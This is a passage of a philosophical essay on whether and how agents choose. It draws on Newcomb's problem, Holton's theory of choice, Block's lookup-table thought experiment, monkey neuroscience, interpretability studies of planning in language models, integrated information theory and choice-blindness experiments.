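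Drescher applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or together with a transparent box holding a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Drescher would take only the closed box, because if he did, the million would be there. Many people would take both, since the contents can no longer change. He admits that he has no full theory of such "would be the case if" claims. But people on both sides imagine the two actions, predict the results and take the action whose result they prefer, so by his account they all make a choice. Looking inside them shows that they are choosing but not whose predictions are correct.

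### Deciding without knowing what is best

In Drescher's machine, the comparison determines the action. Alice's comparison may not determine hers, because the people behind her are getting restless and she still has no idea which flavour is better.

Holton (2009), in *Free Will V*, thinks people need the ability to choose because they often lack the time and information to rank their options. He separates four stages. When Alice orders something, for example, she considers her options, judges that one is best, decides to order it, and orders it. Her judgement is a belief, and her decision produces an intention. If the intention followed automatically from the belief, she would have no choosing left to do. But people frequently decide without first judging which option is best.

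Holton's *The Act of Choice* describes three features of choice. Choosing is something a person does, and her earlier beliefs and desires don't determine her choice. Once she has asked herself what to do, she typically has to choose before she acts, and choosing is typically enough to make her act. These features are compatible with determinism, because other things about her may determine the choice.

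This account handles Alice's fiftieth visit better than the view that choice is a gap in Bob's model of her. If she asks for vanilla out of habit, the question of what to order never comes up and she doesn't choose. If she stops to think about it, she chooses, however confident Bob is about the result, because the ignorance that matters is hers. Holton accepts that someone who always knew which option was best would not need to choose, but he holds that choice is a real process, not an illusion, and that people need it because they know so little.

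Holton says that people do many things without choosing to, and that choosing is usually one of them. He is replying to the objection that if choosing is an act, an agent must choose to do it, choose to make that choice, and so on forever.

It is harder to say how a choice differs from picking at random, as people do with identical tins in a supermarket. Holton answers that choosers often draw on abilities they aren't aware of, as experienced firefighters do when they make good decisions they can't explain. But this example is also a problem for his account. A firefighter might see nothing wrong in a burning house, have a strong feeling that he must get out, and leave minutes before it collapses. He followed a hunch rather than experiencing his options as equal and then picking one. The hunch seems to settle what he does, a role Holton gives to a separate act.

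Picking is also easy, while choosing can be exhausting. One way to repair the account is to say the effort goes into managing one's own thinking, for example by concentrating on the question or refusing to reopen it. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi calls this managerial control. It fits Alice at the counter quite well. The flavour she settles on might come from a process she doesn't control directly, but she can give that process another minute or cut it short.

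Other philosophers think judging and choosing are more closely connected. *Receptivity and the Will* (2009) describes the view that a person's overall judgement about what to do is necessarily connected to her choice, and the standard problem for that view. A man who is trying to give up ice cream can judge that he ought to walk past the shop and, without changing his mind, choose to go in. If this really happens, the connection isn't necessary. Holton can explain it easily, because on his account a person can still exercise the ability to choose when she already knows what would be best. A defender of the connection would have to say that the man briefly changed his mind. Both sides are arguing about what happened inside the man.

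### A customer made of answers

Suppose a robot comes into the shop and orders ice cream as sensibly as Alice does. It asks about the flavours, complains about the price and settles on vanilla. The robot contains only an enormous table of conversations. To reply, it finds one that begins the way this conversation has and says the next line.

Ned Block imagined a machine like this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), but his typed its answers and had to keep up a conversation for an hour. Programmers had written out every sensible conversation of that length in advance. Block thought the machine was no more intelligent than a toaster. He used it to defend psychologism, the view that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and yet differ in intelligence because they process information differently.

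This doesn't imply that only brains like ours are intelligent. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work on quite different principles from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. Many processes can produce intelligence, but looking up a stored reply isn't one of them. Likewise, many processes could compare two flavours, but the robot doesn't compare them at all.

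Block also argues against letting human judges decide whether something thinks. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and answering with stock phrases. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Whether something thinks can't depend on how easily people are fooled, and the same seems true of whether something chooses.

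Interpretivists' simplest reply is that nobody could build the robot. If a shop assistant could say any of 100 things at each turn, the table would need 10²⁰ entries just for the tenth reply, and 10⁸⁰ for the fortieth, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. This supports Dennett's view that success in a wide range of situations is evidence of how a system works inside. But the reply leaves open whether the robot would choose, and a definition of choice should also apply to machines that nobody can build.

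Interpretivists could also say that the choosing happened earlier, when the programmers considered what to write on each line, just as the designers of a thermostat considered how to wire it. That is a natural description of the robot's history. But if lightning had happened to arrange the table, as it arranged Davidson's Swampman, the robot would behave in exactly the same way even though nobody had ever compared the flavours.

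Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the fault is in the machine's linguistic behaviour after all. He compares the machine to a man who woos someone by repeating lines of poetry that a friend whispers to him. We don't credit the man with the poetry, because he is only repeating it. The comparison is apt, but it is hard to see how it helps a behaviourist. A man reciting and a man composing could sound the same to a listener, and the difference between them is in where the words come from.

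An interpretivist could consistently accept that the robot chooses. Its conduct contains a real pattern by Dennett's standard, because "it wants vanilla" describes that conduct far more briefly than the table does. But the robot still lacks something that Alice has, and no interpretation can supply it.

Internal causes also affect how we classify much simpler behaviour. In another work, Block points out that the motions of throwing might be a dance to get ants off if they had a different mental cause. The man with the seizure could have made the same movement as someone throwing a cone away.

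### Watching a brain compare

Researchers can look for the comparison directly. In *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, Rich and Wallis (2016) recorded activity in the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys while they chose between pictures that each stood for one of four sizes of reward. This area, behind the forehead and just above the eyes, helps animals choose according to what they like.

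Rich and Wallis first showed the monkeys one picture at a time and trained a program to recognise the neural activity that went with each size of reward. They then ran the program on trials with two pictures. Within a single trial, the activity alternated between the states for the two available options, and the pattern of alternation predicted whether the monkey would decide quickly or hesitate. If the program had been finding patterns in noise, it should have detected reward sizes that weren't on offer just as often, but it detected them less often.

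This looks very much like going back and forth between two flavours, and it happened before the monkey responded. But this doesn't show that the activity affected the decision. It could have been a by-product of a comparison elsewhere in the brain.

According to Neuroscience News' *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices*, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and his colleagues tested this by sending a fairly strong current into the same area while a monkey was considering one of two options. The monkey then became more likely to pick the other option. Stimulation can spread beyond its target, but a by-product wouldn't explain why the effect depended on which option the monkey was considering.

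Other recordings suggest that the area represents several parts of the decision separately. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarises experiments in which monkeys chose between juices. Some cells responded to the value of one of the juices on offer, some to the identity of the chosen juice, and some to its value. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, also found that activity representing value could be separated from activity representing the choice. This is what we would expect if valuing and choosing are different steps, though a monkey's valuation of a juice is very different from the judgement about what is best that Holton describes.

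### Rabbits and habits

Researchers can also look for a process of choosing in language models, because they can read and change every number inside a model. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it might begin a line without a plan for how the line will end. Researchers can use rhyme to check whether it has one.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. The researchers gave the model a line ending in "grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. The second line normally ended with "rabbit", but when they suppressed the internal features associated with that word, it ended with "habit". The features must therefore have influenced the line before the model reached its last word. The researchers reported that the model plans ahead for both words. The change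 of ending alone doesn't prove this, because the model might have come up with "habit" only after they suppressed the "rabbit" features.

A model's internal state can also contain information about a future word without that information affecting the output. For this reason, *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which studies rhyming couplets, separates two conditions. The first is that a simple program can read the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at a particular point much better than at other points. The second, stricter condition is that the model mostly switches to a new rhyme when researchers replace that state with one from a run with that rhyme as its target. Only the second condition shows that the information steers the output.

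Choosing also requires alternatives. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for them inside models working with made-up grammars, path-finding puzzles and ordinary text. They compressed the models' internal states into short codes and measured how much information each code carried about possible continuations. For example, when a model takes the left of two correct routes through a maze, its earlier state may also carry information about the right-hand route. They found such information about unused alternatives in several tasks.

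*Before the Choice* (2026) explains why this isn't yet evidence that the model considered an option. Kenneth Li and colleagues had earlier shown that a network trained on moves in the board game Othello represents the position of the pieces. Since the position determines which moves are legal, a researcher could train a program to read every legal move from the network's state, even if the network represented only the board and the program computed the moves. An alternative can show up in a model's state because the state describes the surroundings, because the model computed where the alternative leads, or because the researchers' program reconstructed it, and more than one of these can be true at once.

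The best current evidence shows that some models represent where a line is going, and that some keep information about continuations they don't use. It doesn't yet show a language model predicting the results of several actions and selecting one by comparing those results, as Drescher's creature does. This may be partly because researchers have mostly studied single steps of output. A model that writes out two plans and compares them before acting does part of the comparison in its text, where anyone can read it, although what it writes may not determine its action.

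### Who says the signal is an option?

Calling a pattern of activity "the chocolate option" looks like interpretation. Rich and Wallis's program had only the labels they gave it. In the juice experiments, researchers inferred how much each monkey valued each juice from its choices, then used those values to interpret its neurons, so they relied on revealed preference and its assumptions. Neuroscientists also disagree about what this brain area does. According to the value theory, it represents how good the options are, while according to a rival theory, it contains something more like a map of the task the animal is doing. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* examines how theories of the area's function have changed.

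Searle would add that computation itself is observer-relative, so "comparing" is only a description we apply to neurons. But descriptions of a process can be wrong. If a state stands for chocolate in Alice's decision, it should appear when she considers chocolate, wherever she is looking. Strengthening it should make her more likely to order chocolate, and it should affect her order less once she knows the tub is empty. A researcher needs a theory to think of these tests, but the results depend on Alice's brain, just as hearts pumped blood before anyone had the idea of a pump.

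These tests do rely on things outside the brain. If Burge is right that the content of a thought depends on the thinker's surroundings, then what Alice is comparing depends partly on her relation to her surroundings, but that doesn't make it depend on an observer.

Some philosophers think that outside evidence can never settle what a state is about. MacBride (2023), in *Choice Paralysis*, argues that only conscious experience can settle it. Several contents might fit everything an observer could measure about an agent, including what it would do in other circumstances. MacBride says that without experience, nothing determines which of these contents the agent has in mind, so it can't work out which action would satisfy its desires given its beliefs, and it can't choose. This is an objection to List, whose three requirements for free will don't include experience.

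"Paralysis" seems the wrong word, though. Drescher's creature finishes its comparison and moves towards the fruit whether we say that it wants fruit or that it wants whatever is causing its fruit signal. MacBride's argument may show that we can't say exactly what an unconscious agent chose, but it would take a further argument to show that the agent chose nothing.

### What exists for itself

Integrated information theory, Giulio Tononi's account of what consciousness is, links choice to consciousness more closely. It uses a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how strongly the parts of a system together constrain the system's own past and future states, beyond what the parts would do separately. A system counts as an *intrinsic entity*, one that exists for itself, if no overlapping system, larger or smaller, has a higher Φ. According to the theory, all intrinsic entities are conscious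 and nothing else is.

In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) base their conclusions about free will on the claims that only intrinsic entities exist absolutely and that only what exists can cause. In their view, when Alice deliberates, she has real alternatives because they are part of her experience, and she, rather than her neurons or atoms, causes her order.

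If this were right, nobody would have to pick the grouping. List relied on our best theory of human behaviour, and Abel and colleagues said that a boundary requires a commitment from outside the system. Tononi and colleagues would instead use the boundary and level of detail at which the system has the most causal power over itself, although working these out for a whole brain is far beyond anyone's ability.

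The theory also implies that an ordinary computer breaks up into many tiny entities, whatever program it runs, because each component directly affects only a few others. A perfect simulation of Alice's brain on such a computer would compare the flavours and ask for vanilla, but nothing would choose, because no single thing there would exist for itself. The creature with the fruit and the cliff wouldn't choose either. A machine with the same program but different hardware might, if its parts influenced one another as densely as the parts of a brain do. Drescher and Tononi therefore both put choice inside the agent but disagree about which machines could choose.

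One of several criticisms of the theory came in 2019, when Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out that one can replace a network with feedback loops with a larger one in which signals only travel forwards. Over a limited time, both give the same responses to the same inputs. The second has a Φ of zero, so the theory implies that it isn't conscious, but it would give the same answer as the first if someone asked how choosing felt. Experiments that rely on what systems say and do therefore couldn't confirm the difference. Defenders can reply, as Block would, that systems can behave identically and still differ internally in ways that matter. But the forward-only network can still carry out the comparison that Block's table leaves out, and it lacks only a physical arrangement that is essential according to the theory.

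The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calculated that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing we would call thinking. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, but most people would reject the theory before accepting that. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience, a charge others in the field thought unfair.

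The claim that "only what exists can cause" is controversial when "exists" means "exists for itself", because it then implies that a thermostat doesn't really cause anything. The claim is hard to deny in the ordinary sense of "exists", in which thermostats exist and turn on heaters. Tononi and colleagues have a separate account of things that, like thermostats, exist only extrinsically. But their argument gives anyone who rejects their special sense of existence little reason to think that an unconscious process can't choose.

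### Reasons for the wrong face

Alice may feel that she needs no theory to know that she chose, because she was there. Samuel Johnson argued similarly about free will: "Sir we know our will is free, and there's an end on't." If the experience of choosing guarantees that one has chosen, every chooser has proof that no outside observer could refute.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested how well people keep track of their own choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had not chosen, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

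The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked. In the remaining 354 switched trials, participants noticed only 46 of the switches (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time to decide and faces that looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27%. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, then let anyone who claimed to have suspected something pick out the switched photographs. Including the switches identified this way, participants detected at most 26% of all the switches. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed a switch like that.

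The team had already tried the idea on computer screens.

| What people chose between | People | Switches detected, then or later |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns on a screen | 20 | 19% |
| Women's faces on a screen | 22 | 32% |
| Men's faces on a screen, with eye tracking | 18 | 37% |
| Women's faces on cards | 118 | at most 26% |

People who missed the switch defended the face they had been handed with as much confidence, detail and feeling as they showed when nothing had been switched. Some mentioned features that only the new face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, which can't have been their reasons for choosing. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original, such as her smile, while holding a picture of a woman who looked solemn, so their first reasons hadn't always disappeared.

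Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews ruled out the possibility that participants were just too polite to mention the switch. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that the effect also appeared in later experiments that took social pressure, attention and engagement into account. It also occurs with food. When researchers secretly swapped samples that people had tasted and chosen between, no more than half noticed even a change from cinnamon-apple to bitter grapefruit.

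*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to continue the work of Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often can't report what influenced them. The method provides good evidence for their claim. A fluent, sincere explanation of a choice can be false, and the person giving it may not even have made that choice.

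The card-switching experiment is much weaker evidence that people don't choose. The switch came after people had pointed to a face, so it couldn't have affected whether they compared the faces first. The experiment also doesn't test what choosing felt like, because the experimenters asked about the choice only after handing over the wrong card. Little depended on the answer, and Johansson and colleagues expect that most people would have caught the switches immediately if they had been told to look for them. They draw no conclusion about the mechanism. A person asked to explain her choice might simply describe what is attractive about the face she is holding, which is easy to do for either face.

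Holton mentions the psychologist Daryl Bem's idea that people learn about themselves partly by looking at what they have chosen. The participants may have been doing this. A participant who finds herself holding the dark-haired woman's photo infers that she must like dark hair, as Bob might infer about her if he came in at that point. She is interpreting herself from false evidence the experimenter gave her. Her interpretation doesn't make it true that she chose the dark-haired woman, because a minute earlier she had looked at both faces and pointed to the other one.
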